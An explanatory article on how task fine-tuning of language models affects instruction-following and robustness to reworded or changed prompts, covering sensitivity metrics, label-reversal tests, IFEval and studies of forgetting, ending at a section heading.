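# How fine-tuning on task data affects instruction-following and robustness to changed prompts

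## What is task fine-tuning, and what can go wrong when the prompt later changes?

Task fine-tuning means training a language model further on examples of one task, usually by having it imitate given answers. Companies use it to make a general-purpose chat model better at a particular job, such as sorting support tickets or taking restaurant bookings. The model is normally better at that job as long as it gets the same instruction as in training, but its behaviour under a different instruction is much harder to predict.

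A developer ran into this in 2023 or early 2024 and described it in a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *GPT-3.5-Turbo*. The developer had fine-tuned that model, on default settings, with 5,000 restaurant-reservation conversations, and then wanted it to ask callers for an email address before ending the conversation. That question appeared nowhere in the training data. The developer tried several prompts, but the model kept following the flow of the training conversations.

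Another user called this overfitting and blamed a default setting that runs the training over the data too many times. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, uses that word for a model that memorises its dataset instead of learning something general. That may be what happened, but the thread does not establish it. A model can ignore a request to collect email addresses even if it handles new booking calls well, in which case it isn't overfitted in the usual sense. The same user more usefully suggested trying the prompts on plain GPT-3.5 Turbo, since chatbots don't typically slip in a question like this. Nobody in the thread reported doing so. The fine-tuning may have taken away less of the model's ability to follow instructions than the developer thought.

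### Prompts, chat templates and instruction tuning

A prompt is all the text that a model receives before it starts to answer. In a chat application, it often begins with a system prompt, in which the developer sets out how the model should act, followed by the user's messages. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the manual for a widely used software library, a chat template joins these parts into a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Special markers usually show where each speaker's turn begins or ends. These markers are conventions that vary between models. Two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different markers, and either model would perform much worse with the wrong ones.

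A system prompt is text near the front of the sequence, and it affects the model's answer only to the extent that earlier training has made the model respond to it.

Most of that training is instruction tuning. A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, which makes it good at plausible continuations. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) points out that this alone does not guarantee that the model will do what a user asks. Developers therefore fine-tune it on many different instructions with suitable answers, hoping it will also follow instructions it has never seen. Task fine-tuning usually starts from a model that has already been instruction-tuned, which we call the initial model.

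Instruction tuning and task fine-tuning can use the same training method, but they use different data. Instruction-tuning data covers many instructions, while task fine-tuning data often covers only one.

### The training objective

The usual method for both is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer supplies prompts together with the right answers, and the training raises the probability that the model assigns to those answers. Suppose an example consists of an instruction $I$, an input $x$ (a film review, say) and an answer $y$ made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is then

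$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid I, x, y_{<t})
$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer that comes before token $t$. The sum is minus the log-probability of the whole answer, given the instruction and the input. If the right answer is the single token "positive" and the model gives it a probability of 0.80, the loss is about 0.22. At a probability of 0.99 it is about 0.01.

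Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a common fine-tuning tool, describes the training loss as token-level cross-entropy. When the data are pairs of prompts and answers, the tool by default computes the loss only on the answer tokens. The model isn't trained to predict the instruction, which affects the loss only because the model's predictions of the answer are conditioned on it.

In a second forum case, *Prompt Usage for Fine-Tuned Models*, a developer had trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to clean up research papers, using a short instruction to clean the text and format it for readability. The final training loss was 0.0043. If that figure is an average per token, the model was giving the correct next token a probability of about 99.6%. Such a low loss is less remarkable here than it would be for open conversation, because cleaning a paper is mostly copying. The developer then switched to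 a longer instruction to keep all the content and take special care with numbers and citations, and saw no improvement. Again, there was no comparison with the initial model, and the outputs may have left little to improve.

Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, while other methods adjust only a small set. One of these, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and learns a correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two much thinner matrices, so a rank-16 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Microsoft's hosted service uses LoRA, according to the company's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. Both approaches can minimise the same loss, so the argument that follows applies to either.

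### Why a fixed instruction leaves the outcome open

Developers have good reason to use one instruction throughout. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends including the instructions that worked best before fine-tuning in every training example, in the same format that will be used after training. This advice is sensible if the prompt will never change, but it makes $I$ constant across the dataset.

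Now let $I'$ be some other instruction. The loss contains the probability of answers given $I$ and contains no term at all for answers given $I'$. Take a classifier that a developer trains on film reviews with the instruction "Classify this review as positive or negative." At least three quite different models would do equally well on that training set:

1. One gives the sentiment label for any review, whatever the instruction.
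2. One gives the improved label when it sees the training instruction, and otherwise behaves exactly like the initial model.
3. One has become better at judging sentiment and uses that skill in whatever way the current instruction requires.

Comparing their losses doesn't distinguish the models, and neither does testing them on new reviews with the training instruction. The developer presumably wants the third model, but nothing in the data favors it over the others.

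That doesn't mean that behaviour under $I'$ stays where it was. The same weights produce the answers to both prompts, so training on one can move the other. For a single small step of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the change in the log-probability of an answer $z$ under the new instruction is approximately

$$
\Delta \log p_\theta(z \mid I', x) \approx \eta \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid I', x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid I, x)
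$$

The dot product measures whether the weight changes that make $y$ more likely under the old instruction also make $z$ more likely under the new one. Suppose $I'$ asks for the opposite label. The two prompts share the entire review and most of the template, so the product may well be positive for the trained label, in which case training pushes the model towards an answer that is now wrong. But if the network processes the changed prompt rather differently, the product may be close to zero, and training then has little effect under $I'$. Which one happens depends on the initial model and the details of training.

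The restaurant case is consistent with this. The training conversations had the model say something else at the point where the email question belonged, so minimizing the loss lowered the question's probability under the training prompt. Nothing in training directly controlled whether this effect carried over to the developer's new prompts.

One obvious remedy is to vary the training prompts, so that the loss covers more than one instruction. Another is to mix in general instruction data, meaning prompts and answers for many kinds of request unrelated to the task, so that the loss also covers other requests on other inputs. Neither remedy necessarily includes the same review under a different instruction with a different correct answer, which is the case that would most directly distinguish the three classifiers.

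### Three properties and two failures

"Robust to changed prompts" can mean several things, some of which conflict. One is rewording robustness, which is how little performance changes across prompts that ask for the same thing. If the user asks "Is this reviewer happy with the film? Answer positive or negative," the request is the same as before, so the answer should be too. The opposite of rewording robustness is prompt sensitivity, which is how much performance varies across such prompts.

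A model that follows a changed instruction should change its answer when the user asks for the opposite label. To separate this ability from competence at the task, Farajidizaji and Raina give a model the same text twice, once with the usual instruction and once with an instruction to return the opposite sentiment. Asking for the label in French is a milder change, since the task stays the same and only the form of the answer differs. Asking for a summary is a larger change, because it hardly requires the trained skill.

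General instruction-following is how well the model meets requests unrelated to the trained task. Researchers often score it with IFEval, a benchmark of requirements that a program can check, such as the length of an answer or the presence of a keyword. Willison (2023), in *Fine-tuning GPT3.5-turbo based on 140k slack messages*, describes a model that lost some of this ability. Ross Lazerowitz had trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 140,000 of his own workplace chat messages, and when he asked the model for a 500-word blog post, it replied that it would work on that in the morning.

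Two opposite failures cut across these properties. Hardwiring is producing the trained behaviour even when the prompt asks for another, as the first of the three classifiers does. Conditionalization is showing the trained behaviour mainly when the prompt resembles the training prompt, as the second does. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, use the latter term for a learned trait that a model expresses only when specific features of the context are present. For a favourable review, the pure forms of the two failures would look like this:

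| Later instruction | Correct response | Hardwired classifier | Conditionalized classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same request, reworded | "positive" | "positive" | The initial model's answer, without the gains from training |
| Give the opposite label | "negative" | "positive" | "negative", if the initial model could do this |
| Give the label in French | "positif" | "positive" | "positif", if the initial model could do this |
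| Summarise the review | A summary | "positive" | A summary of the initial model's quality |

The first row matters for testing because a hardwired classifier is perfectly robust to rewording, so it would get full marks on a test that only rephrases the instruction. A conditionalized model would likewise get full marks on a test that only changes the task, since it follows the new instruction as well as the initial model did. The best outcome is a model that also applies what it learned in training to the new task. When asked for the opposite label, such a model would be more accurate than the initial model, because reversing a label reliably requires knowing the true one.

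A real model could show both behaviours: hardwired for prompts similar to the training prompt, but falling back on its old behaviour for very different ones.

Developers have reported both failures. An earlier OpenAI guide warned that if developers shortened the instructions in their training examples to save money, the model would probably behave as if the full instructions were there, and it might be hard to make it ignore these "baked-in" instructions later. This is a warning about hardwiring, but it covers only instructions the developer has cut, so it is narrower than the restaurant case would call for. In the forum thread *Fine tuning*, a developer quoted the passage but reported the opposite problem, that the model behaved as trained only when the prompt included the system prompt from training. One person replied that anything in the training gets baked in, and suggested more training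 or more data. Another agreed with the developer from experience and advised always keeping the system prompt.

These reports are consistent if the loss doesn't determine the outcome, and experiments have since produced both outcomes. OpenAI has dropped the warning from its current advice and notes only that a model may need more examples if the developer leaves out the instructions. OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service, and the last existing customers are due to lose the ability to start new training jobs on 6 January 2027. Microsoft still offers hosted fine-tuning, and developers can train models with published weights on their own machines.

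## How is a model's response to changed prompts measured?

Robustness to rewording and obedience to a changed instruction need separate tests. Most published formulas are for rewording tests, which are easy to run on any benchmark but also easy to misread. The scoring method can make stable answers look unstable, and a model that gives the same answer regardless of the instruction gets a perfect score.

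### Variation between scores

Suppose a developer has written $K$ instructions that all ask for the same thing. The developer runs one fixed model, with weights $\theta$, on the same test examples under each instruction $I_k$ and gets a score $M(\theta, I_k)$, such as accuracy. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, defines instruction sensitivity as the sample standard deviation of these scores:

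$$
S(\theta) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( M(\theta, I_k) - \bar{M} \right)^2}
$$

where $\bar{M}$ is the average score. If every wording gives the same score, $S$ is zero. The effect of fine-tuning is then $\Delta S = S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}$, and a negative value means that the model has become more robust to rewording. Two training runs on the same data can also give somewhat different models, which is a separate source of variation. Choi therefore calculates $S$ for each trained model and only then averages over the runs.

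An older measure is the performance spread, the best score minus the worst. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, along with a tool called FormatSpread. The tool generates prompt formats that differ only in details such as capital letters, spacing, separators and option numbering. It uses half of a fixed testing budget to search for the best format and half to search for the worst. With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 accuracy points, and the largest difference for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points.

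Those were models from 2023, and larger models have since become much steadier. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on ten tasks. The average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. On some tasks, even the two large models had spreads of 8 to 10 points.

Spread is the natural measure for someone worried about the worst case, but it tends to grow with the number of wordings tried. If scores followed a normal distribution, the expected spread would be about 3.1 standard deviations with ten wordings and 5.0 with a hundred. So spreads from studies with different numbers of prompts aren't comparable, and Sclar and colleagues describe their ten-format figures as a lower bound. The standard deviation doesn't tend to grow in this way, but it can be small even when one prompt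 among many good ones is disastrous. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), in a review of earlier work, cites a case in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and about 45 points more with its best.

The invented results below illustrate the measures. A sentiment classifier labels five film reviews under four equivalent instructions, and 1 marks a correct label.

| Instruction | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Review 4 | Review 5 | Accuracy |
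|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The average accuracy is 0.80, and the four deviations from it are 0, 0, −0.20 and 0.20. Their squares add up to 0.08, so $S = \sqrt{0.08/3} \approx 0.16$. The spread is 1.00 − 0.60 = 0.40.

A second invented classifier makes exactly one mistake under each instruction, but on a different review each time. Its accuracy is always 0.80, so both $S$ and the spread are zero, even though the wording affects whether the label is right on four of the five reviews.

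### Variation between individual answers

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, designed a measure for this situation. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the model answers a particular question correctly under wording $i$, and 0 otherwise. (For open-ended tasks, $Y_i$ can be a quality score between 0 and 1.) The sensitivity for that question is the average difference over all pairs of wordings:

$$
s = \frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |Y_i - Y_j|
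$$

PromptSensiScore (PSS) is the average of $s$ over all questions. When answers are scored right or wrong, $s$ is the chance that the model answers a question correctly with one of two randomly chosen wordings but not the other. If $m$ of the $K$ wordings give a correct answer, then $s = m(K-m)/\binom{K}{2}$.

In the table, reviews 1 and 2 contribute 0, reviews 3 and 5 contribute 3/6 each, and review 4 contributes 4/6, so PSS is 0.33. The second classifier looked perfectly stable, but its PSS is 0.40, which makes it the less stable of the two. Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a PSS below 0.1 as high robustness, though they add that some uses need greater robustness.

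A simpler measure is output consistency. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) defines it as the share of examples on which the model gives the same prediction under every template. Output consistency is 2 out of 5 for the first classifier and 1 out of 5 for the second. The measure is strict because one deviating answer out of ten counts as much as an even split.

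Right-or-wrong scores also miss changes among wrong answers. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is more stable than one that gives a new wrong answer for each wording, though both have an accuracy of zero. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, avoid the problem by working with probabilities and leaving correctness out altogether. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be complete prompts that ask the same thing, and let $y_j$ be the model's answer to $x_j$, with $L_{y_j}$ tokens. Their index for this set of prompts is

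$$
\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{\left| \log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j) \right|}{L_{y_j}}
$$

$\psi$ measures how much the log-probability per token of each answer the model gave changes when the prompt is replaced with another wording. The full index averages $\psi$ over many sets of wordings. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" (one token) to two wordings, with a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. The measures discussed so far register no variation, but $\psi = \log 0.9 - \log 0.6 \approx 0.41$.

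That may be useful as an early sign that the answer will flip on a harder review, but a user who sees only the label would notice nothing. The index also needs the model's probabilities, which hosted services don't always provide. Its main advantage is that it works for open-ended writing, where no single answer is correct. Chatterjee and colleagues found that template changes mattered most on multiple-choice questions and paraphrases mattered most in open-ended tasks. A robustness score for one kind of change is therefore a poor guide to robustness to another.

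The last approach estimates the whole distribution of scores instead of a single number. Testing 100 templates on every example in a large benchmark is expensive. PromptEval, a method from Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, tests only a small fraction of the template-example pairs and predicts the rest with a statistical model borrowed from educational testing:

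$$
P(\text{template } i \text{ gives a correct answer on example } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}
$$

Here $\theta_i$ (not the model's weights) measures how well the template works and $\beta_j$ how hard the example is. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Polo and colleagues accurately estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates with about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations. They read the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, the median as typical performance, and the 5% quantile as what a user with no experience of prompting might get. The formula assumes that a better template is better for every example, so it is better suited to estimating average scores than to finding which individual answers flip.

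### When the scoring method causes the variation

All of these measures need a rule for deciding what the model answered, and the choice of rule can greatly change the result. Under free generation, the model writes an answer, which a program, a person or another model then interprets. Under forced choice, a program compares the probabilities the model gives to the allowed answers and picks the highest.

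In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 when a program compared the probabilities of the options. It fell to 0.005 when the model wrote its answer freely and a second language model judged whether it was correct. The ranking of four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation.

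Their own check with human annotators gave more mixed results. The annotators judged answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, and for 73% of the questions all 12 templates led to the same verdict. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, this was true of only 52%. So on nearly half of those questions, at least one change of template changed whether the answer was correct, even under careful scoring. Average accuracy can stay almost constant while this happens, as with the second invented classifier.

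Forced choice can also be the more stable method. Seleznyov and colleagues compared it with free generation on eight open models, and free generation varied more on all eight. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 0.16 with free generation and 0.015 with forced choice. Differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results. Seleznyov and colleagues put two worked examples in every prompt and required an exact match with the expected text, which is the kind of rigid rule that a judging model replaces.

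A forgiving judge, however, can give credit for an answer that breaks a formatting instruction. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) measured format and category choice separately. They had eight open models classify 4,000 news articles and return each result as JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. With the original prompt, 98.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's outputs contained valid JSON. With one paraphrase, only 31.2% did, although the model chose the same news category as before for 94% of the articles. Repeating the original prompt changed very little, so random variation doesn't explain the drop. A test of the categories alone would have missed this drop, even though a program that needs the JSON would have failed on most articles.

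Choi's comparison is the most relevant one here, because it covers a model before and after task fine-tuning. The task was to decide whether a product was relevant to a shopping query. Choi trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 examples with one fixed instruction, repeated this with a second instruction, and tested all the models with ten wordings. Free generation and forced choice agreed that average accuracy rose from about 0.66 to 0.67, but they disagreed about sensitivity:

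| Model | $S$, free generation | $S$, forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0121 | 0.0136 |
| Trained with instruction 1 | 0.0141 | 0.0119 |
| Trained with instruction 10 | 0.0171 | 0.0138 |

Fine-tuning appears to make the model more sensitive to wording with free generation, but with forced choice, sensitivity falls slightly or stays the same. On average, 99.8% of the generated answers began with a valid label, so badly formatted answers don't explain the difference. Choi doesn't identify the cause. It may be that free generation picks the most probable first token and then continues, whereas forced choice compares the probability of each complete label. The two methods can disagree in close cases if a label has several tokens.

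The differences are also very small. All the accuracies before training are multiples of 1/600, which suggests a test set of 600 query-product pairs. The rise from 0.0121 to 0.0141 would then correspond to roughly one pair. Choi gives confidence intervals for a separate experiment on passage ranking but not for this one.

The ten test wordings also included both training instructions, and each trained model scored highest on the instruction it was trained with. That high score adds to the measured variation but isn't evidence about new wordings. If the trained instruction is left out (recalculated from Choi's accuracies, averaged over training runs), the first increase under free generation becomes a decrease, from about 0.012 to 0.008, while the second remains an increase, from about 0.012 to 0.015. The experiment is good evidence that the scoring method matters, but weak evidence that fine-tuning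 raised sensitivity.

The choice of prompts can also inflate a model's measured sensitivity to prompt changes. Many studies use minimal prompts that present a text without explaining the task or listing the allowed labels. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten such prompts with ten fuller instructions on each of seven datasets. On multiple-choice questions, performance varied by 20–30% across the minimal prompts and by only 2–3% across the fuller ones. The results for text classification were less clear, and in some cases the fuller instructions gave lower accuracy or greater variation.

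Minimal prompts can mislead when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because the initial model has to infer the task and the labels, while the fine-tuned model has learned both from its training data. Sensitivity to minimal prompts would probably drop after fine-tuning even if the model had become no better at understanding a reworded instruction. A fair test would use complete instructions, keep the training instruction out of the test set, and score both models in the same way, preferably with more than one scoring method.

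### Why a low score can mean that the model ignores the prompt

Even a perfectly executed rewording test gives full marks to a completely hardwired model, one whose answers depend on the input but not on the instruction:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid I, x) = p_\theta(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every instruction } I
$$

Apart from any randomness in sampling, such a model gets the same score under every wording, so $S$ and the spread are zero. Its answer to each question also stays the same, so PSS is zero and output consistency is 100%. In the POSIX formula, each answer has the same probability under every wording, so every difference is zero. None of the measures can distinguish this model from one that understands every rewording perfectly.

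Checking accuracy as well doesn't help, because the hardwired sentiment classifier is accurate on the only request that a rewording test makes.

The wording of an instruction can affect a model more than the meaning does, which is close to the opposite of what a developer wants. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, gave an 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model several kinds of instruction on seven datasets. Some were correct but newly written. Others came from the model's instruction-tuning data but belonged to a completely different task with the same output format. On average, the model did better with the familiar instructions for the wrong task. It must have worked out much of what to do from the input and the answer options, but it wasn't ignoring the instruction entirely, since unfamiliar wordings reduced its performance.

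A fall in $S$ after task fine-tuning could mean that the model has become better at recognising the request in different forms, or that it has stopped using the instruction. Choi's passage-ranking experiment, where sensitivity fell sharply in the smaller models, included only rewordings, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. A third, less worrying possible explanation is that accurate models have less room to vary. Zhuo and colleagues found that on the easier benchmarks, models with higher average scores tended to have lower PSS.

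A low sensitivity score therefore needs a second test beside it, in which the correct answer changes with the instruction.

It isn't always clear whether a new prompt rewords a request or changes it. One of Choi's training instructions for passage ranking is to label whether a passage answers the query. Another uses the same two labels but requires the answer to be direct and substantial. A careful reader might label a borderline passage differently under the two instructions. If an evaluator treated them as equivalent and scored both against one fixed set of labels, a model that responded to the difference would look unstable.

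### Tests that change the request

Reversing or renaming the labels is an easy way to change a classification task. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) turned this into a general method in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*. A verbalizer is the rule that assigns a word to each class. For sentiment, their natural rules include "positive" for a positive review, neutral rules use unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", and unnatural rules reverse the usual words. The reviews and the required judgement stay the same, so the test isolates whether the model uses the rule in its instructions.

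Scores on reversed labels need careful reading. Suppose a model judges a review correctly with probability $a$ and obeys the reversal with probability $q$, independently of each other. Its accuracy on the reversed task is then

$$
qa + (1-q)(1-a)
$$

With $a = 0.9$, a model that always obeys the instruction scores 90%, and one that always ignores it scores 10%. A score of 50% would mean that the model obeys about half the time. If $a$ is 0.5, however, the score is 50% for any value of $q$, because a model that can't do the task is right half the time whether or not it reverses its answers.

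Li and colleagues tested nine datasets with 100 examples for each rule. Averaged over the unnatural rules, two older model families, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, scored well below chance, which suggests that they often kept to the usual labels. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 15.7 points lower on unnatural rules than on natural ones, and only about as well as guessing when the original label names were swapped. Results varied widely between tasks, and some models handled reversed sentiment labels very well. These results are weak evidence about current models, but the method is still useful. Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) used it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* to compare models before and after fine-tuning on images, and found that scores generally fell.

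The scoring method also affects the results. Shiono and colleagues give partial credit for overlapping words. If the expected answer is "positive" and the model writes "the movie review is positive", it scores only 0.4, although the label is right. A drop in this score could therefore come from wordier answers as well as from failure to follow instructions.

To separate obedience from competence more directly, an evaluator can compare the model's new answer with its own earlier answer instead of the true one. *ChEF* (2023), a set of tests for models that handle images and text, calls this the match ratio. Let $f(I, x)$ be the model's answer under the ordinary instruction, $f(I', x)$ its answer under the changed one, and $v$ the renaming rule. Over $n$ inputs, the ratio is

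$$
\text{MR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[ f(I', x_i) = v(f(I, x_i)) \right]
$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the answers correspond and 0 if they don't. A model that misjudges a review but faithfully reverses its own mistaken label gets full credit. For fine-tuned models this can mislead in one case. A conditionalized model may use its improved judgement under the training prompt and its older, poorer judgement under the new one. The two answers will then sometimes fail to correspond even though the model obeyed, so accuracy on the changed task should accompany the ratio.

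For milder changes, such as asking for the label in French or inside a JSON object, a program can check the result. The labels have to differ visibly between the versions, so a request for French can't be tested on a classifier that answers "1" or "0", which are written the same way in French.

The most controlled design varies the training prompt as well as the test prompt. Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model to say whether film reviews are favourable, and another to say whether the same reviews mention an actor. Both copies answer "yes" or "no". The developer then asks each copy both questions. A copy is responding to its prompt if it answers whichever question it is given, and is hardwired if it always answers the one it was trained on. Researchers can test automated judges in a similar way by reversing the scoring rubric.

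Only reviews for which the old and new questions have different correct answers show whether a model follows the new question. A favourable review that mentions an actor gets a "yes" to both. If the answers differ on a fraction $d$ of the test examples, a model that ignores the new question but always answers the old one correctly will score $1-d$. With $d = 0.1$ that is 90%, which looks like excellent instruction-following. Evaluators should therefore report results on the differing examples separately.

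### IFEval and its successors

Label reversals stay close to the trained task, whereas IFEval is the usual benchmark for general instruction-following. Researchers at Google published it in 2023. Each of its roughly 500 prompts combines a request, such as writing an essay, with one or more checkable constraints. The 25 types of constraint include length, keywords, a particular language, all lower case, no commas, and JSON output. Scoring is cheap and repeatable because no person or model has to judge whether the answer is good.

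IFEval has two main scores. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints that the model meets, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which it meets all of them. For example, if one prompt has two constraints and another has one, a model that misses one of the two constraints in the first prompt and meets the other two scores 2/3 at the instruction level and 1/2 at the prompt level. Each score has a strict and a loose version. The loose version does not penalize things like an introductory sentence before the answer. Papers that report an "IFEval" score without further detail may be reporting different ones of these four numbers.

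The programs check the constraints but not the rest of the request. Our hardwired classifier, asked for an essay in lower case without commas, would answer "positive" and satisfy both constraints. It would fail constraints such as a minimum length or a required keyword, so its total score would be low but not zero. A model can also write a good essay and lose the point for a single comma.

Developers may also train models specifically for a fixed list of constraint types, which is partly why the Allen Institute for AI released IFBench in 2025. Its 58 new types of checkable constraint reduce the advantage of a model trained only on the 25 in IFEval. Meta's Multi-IF, from 2024, spreads checkable instructions over three turns of conversation, in several languages, and tests whether a model still follows earlier constraints when later ones are added.

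These benchmarks are also limited for a fine-tuned model because their prompts look nothing like the training prompt. The restaurant model that wouldn't ask callers for an email address might still write a 300-word essay without commas when asked. A good IFEval score would show that the model had kept its general abilities, but the developer would still need to test changed instructions within a booking call.

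## How much general instruction-following does task training cost?

Task fine-tuning can leave general instruction-following intact or destroy most of it, depending on the model, the data and the training settings. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) measured a bad case in detail. They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. They used two datasets of questions with short factual answers, one drawn from technical documents on energy and engineering and the other from biomedical articles published after the models' release. Each dataset had 9,600 question–answer pairs. They trained each model on each dataset separately, for a total of six runs, with one pass through the data per run.

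The models did learn. On 512 reworded questions about the same facts, the share of correct answers rose by 15 points on average. Meanwhile, their scores on most general benchmarks collapsed:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average change (points) | Range over six runs | Median answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Checkable instructions | −44.9 | −61.7 to −33.3 | 190 and 20 words |
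| MATH-500 | Maths problems | −28.0 | −45.0 to −5.0 | 242 and 42 words |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning questions | −36.0 | −70.0 to −15.6 | 122 and 54 words |
| HumanEval+ | Short programs | −30.5 | −51.6 to −6.2 | 46 and 23 words |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge | −0.4 | −2.1 to +2.8 | No written answer |

In the worst run, SmolLM3-3B's IFEval score fell from 71% to 9%. All the IFEval scores are multiples of 1/120, which suggests a sample of 120 prompts. Each prompt would then be worth about 0.8 points, so chance can't explain drops of this size.

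MMLU was the only benchmark on which scores stayed stable, and the only one that Shi and colleagues scored by forced choice, which doesn't require the model to write anything. The stable score is good evidence that the models kept most of the knowledge that MMLU tests, but it doesn't show whether they could still write usable answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of answers from which the scoring program couldn't extract a result rose from 6% to 45%, so more lenient scoring would probably have found a smaller loss of reasoning ability. The drop on IFEval can't be discounted for the same reason, because following the requested format is much of what that benchmark tests.

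This data taught facts through varied questions, with no fixed instruction like the one in the film-review example. Fine-tuning a chatbot on a company's documentation therefore risks a similar loss, but the loss may not be the same size for a classifier trained on one instruction.

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports large losses, with fine-tuning lowering general-capability scores by 33.2 points on average. It points out that such losses matter even to someone who only cares about the trained task. If a user asks for the solution to a maths problem in lower-case letters, a model that has become better at maths but worse at following such instructions will still fail the request as a whole.

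### Shorter answers and broken instructions

The answers in Shi and colleagues' training data averaged about 30 tokens, while the initial models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. The fine-tuned models kept to the short style even when a request called for a longer answer. For example, one IFEval prompt asks for a letter to a friend, all in lower case, urging them to vote. The original SmolLM3 wrote a 155-word letter that met the constraint. After training on biomedical facts, it replied, "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." This single sentence is too short for a letter, and its capital P breaks the lower-case constraint.

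Shi and colleagues then compared 60 models they had trained with ten methods. Models whose answers had shrunk more tended to have lost more accuracy. The rank correlation was strongest for BIG-Bench Hard (0.84), followed by MATH-500 (0.81) and IFEval (0.77). But the methods also differ in other ways, including how closely they keep the model to its original behaviour, so these correlations don't show that shortening caused the losses.

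The breakdown by type of instruction suggests that brevity was only part of the cause. If it were the only cause, the pass rate should have fallen most on length constraints, but there it fell by only 11 points, from 59% to 48%. It fell from 90% to 35% on formatting constraints such as sections, lists and JSON, and from 90% to 13% on required opening or closing phrases. Brevity probably still contributed to some of these failures, since a 20-word answer has little room for several sections. It may also have hidden some damage, because punctuation constraints, such as avoiding commas, are easy to meet in a single sentence. The pass rate on those fell by less than 10 points.

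A comparison on individual questions supports the same conclusion. Shi and colleagues took the IFEval prompts that the initial model had handled correctly and grouped the fine-tuned models' answers by length relative to the original answer. After standard fine-tuning, answers less than a quarter as long failed 79% of the time. Answers of roughly the original length still failed 43% of the time, though there were only 28 of them. Much longer answers also did badly, so a large change in length in either direction predicted failure. Most of the changes were towards shorter answers.

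Wu, Zhang and colleagues had seen much the same thing two years earlier in *Dancing in Chains* (2024). They trained Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, to answer questions and write summaries using only the passages in its prompt. Average answer lengths in the three training datasets were 6, 23 and 76 tokens. After this training, GPT-4's ratings of the model's replies to open-ended instructions fell by 37.9%.

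Wu and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 was just marking down short replies by looking separately at prompts where the reply had stayed about as long as before. Ratings on these prompts still fell by 22.0%, compared with 36.8% across all prompts, so length can't be the whole explanation. The comparison doesn't give a clean estimate of length's share, because these prompts probably have naturally short answers and may be easier to answer well after this kind of training. Both figures are relative falls in a judge's rating, so they aren't comparable with the point losses on IFEval.

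### Cases with little or no loss

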